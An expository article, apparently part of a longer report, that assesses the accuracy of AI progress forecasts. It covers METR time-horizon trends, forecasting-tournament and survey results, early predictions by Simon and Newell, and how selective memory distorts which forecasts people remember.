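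The AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. That figure averages several categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, after removing some old predictions. One of these, for SWE-bench Verified, was a clear miss, so removing it may explain some of the increase.

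Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's own model. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, but 1.04 is better evidence about the model.

Some forecasters had also considered a much faster rise in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes reasonably compelling arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes.

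### Dates for human-level AI

Early predictions of broad AI milestones were inaccurate. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines could not do this in 1985, and the leading models of late 2026 still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

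Researchers made these forecasts without a measured trend to extrapolate. They had programs that proved theorems and played games, and they assumed other abilities would soon follow. Modern forecasters can use much better data, but they must still assume which score would amount to human-level AI.

Forecasting surveys have differed on who decides whether artificial general intelligence exists. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that instead asked when most members of its own panel would agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said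 2047.

Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to believe. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks.

### Do trend lines beat judgement?

The 2022 tournament provides the most direct comparison between forecasters and simple extrapolation. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that it beat the trend program. However, most of the questions were not about AI, and many concerned slowly changing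 quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple programs predict well.

Forecasters have often expected AI to progress more slowly than the trend implied. In the institute's 2026 survey, they predicted what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours in April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach 5.8. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

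The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Both trends reach eight hours in 2027, so both groups were predicting a slowdown that had not yet appeared in the data. Their prediction could still turn out to be right.

Extending past trends also helped in Epoch's 2025 survey. The crowd's largest underestimate was for Cybench, and some of the people who explained their forecasts had relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending past scores. But extrapolation failed for revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given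 only $19.2 billion.

For benchmarks with several years of results, a trend fitted to recent models has been a better starting point than unaided judgement for forecasting roughly a year ahead. Fitting the trend still takes some judgement, because the forecaster has to choose how many past years to include. Cotra's adjustment to the long-term trend was in the right direction but too small. This evidence doesn't cover forecasts of ten or twenty years. METR published its first trend only in 2025, and Norwegian IQ scores began to fall after decades of steady gains.

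### Which forecasts people remember

A few famous forecasts can give a misleading picture of the record. Suppose 200 people each guess the year of a milestone, and their guesses are spread evenly over the next 20 years. If the milestone arrives in that period, ten people will have named the right year. Those ten may become well known for their foresight, although chance alone would have produced ten correct guesses.

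People also remember surprises better than ordinary results. The 2021 contest is known for underestimating progress on MATH, but progress was slower than forecast on another of its tests, which involved recognising images altered to fool a model. Someone who remembered only the mathematics result would conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI.

The choice of comparison can also make the same result look like a success or a failure. tdko (2025), a forum commenter, called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the graph published with *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. This was a fair criticism of the graph, but others in the discussion took the 2025 results as a sign that growth was levelling off, even though GPT-5's 50% horizon was above METR's seven-month trend. A few months later, models were exceeding expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs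 can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Opus 4.6 as better than expected, even after allowing for the strength of Opus 4.5.

Publishing every forecast and its result avoids most of this selection. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate doesn't measure skill on its own, because the forecasters chose their own questions, graded their own answers, and can raise the rate by making safer predictions. A fairer test would compare each prediction with what a simple trend line implied on the same day.
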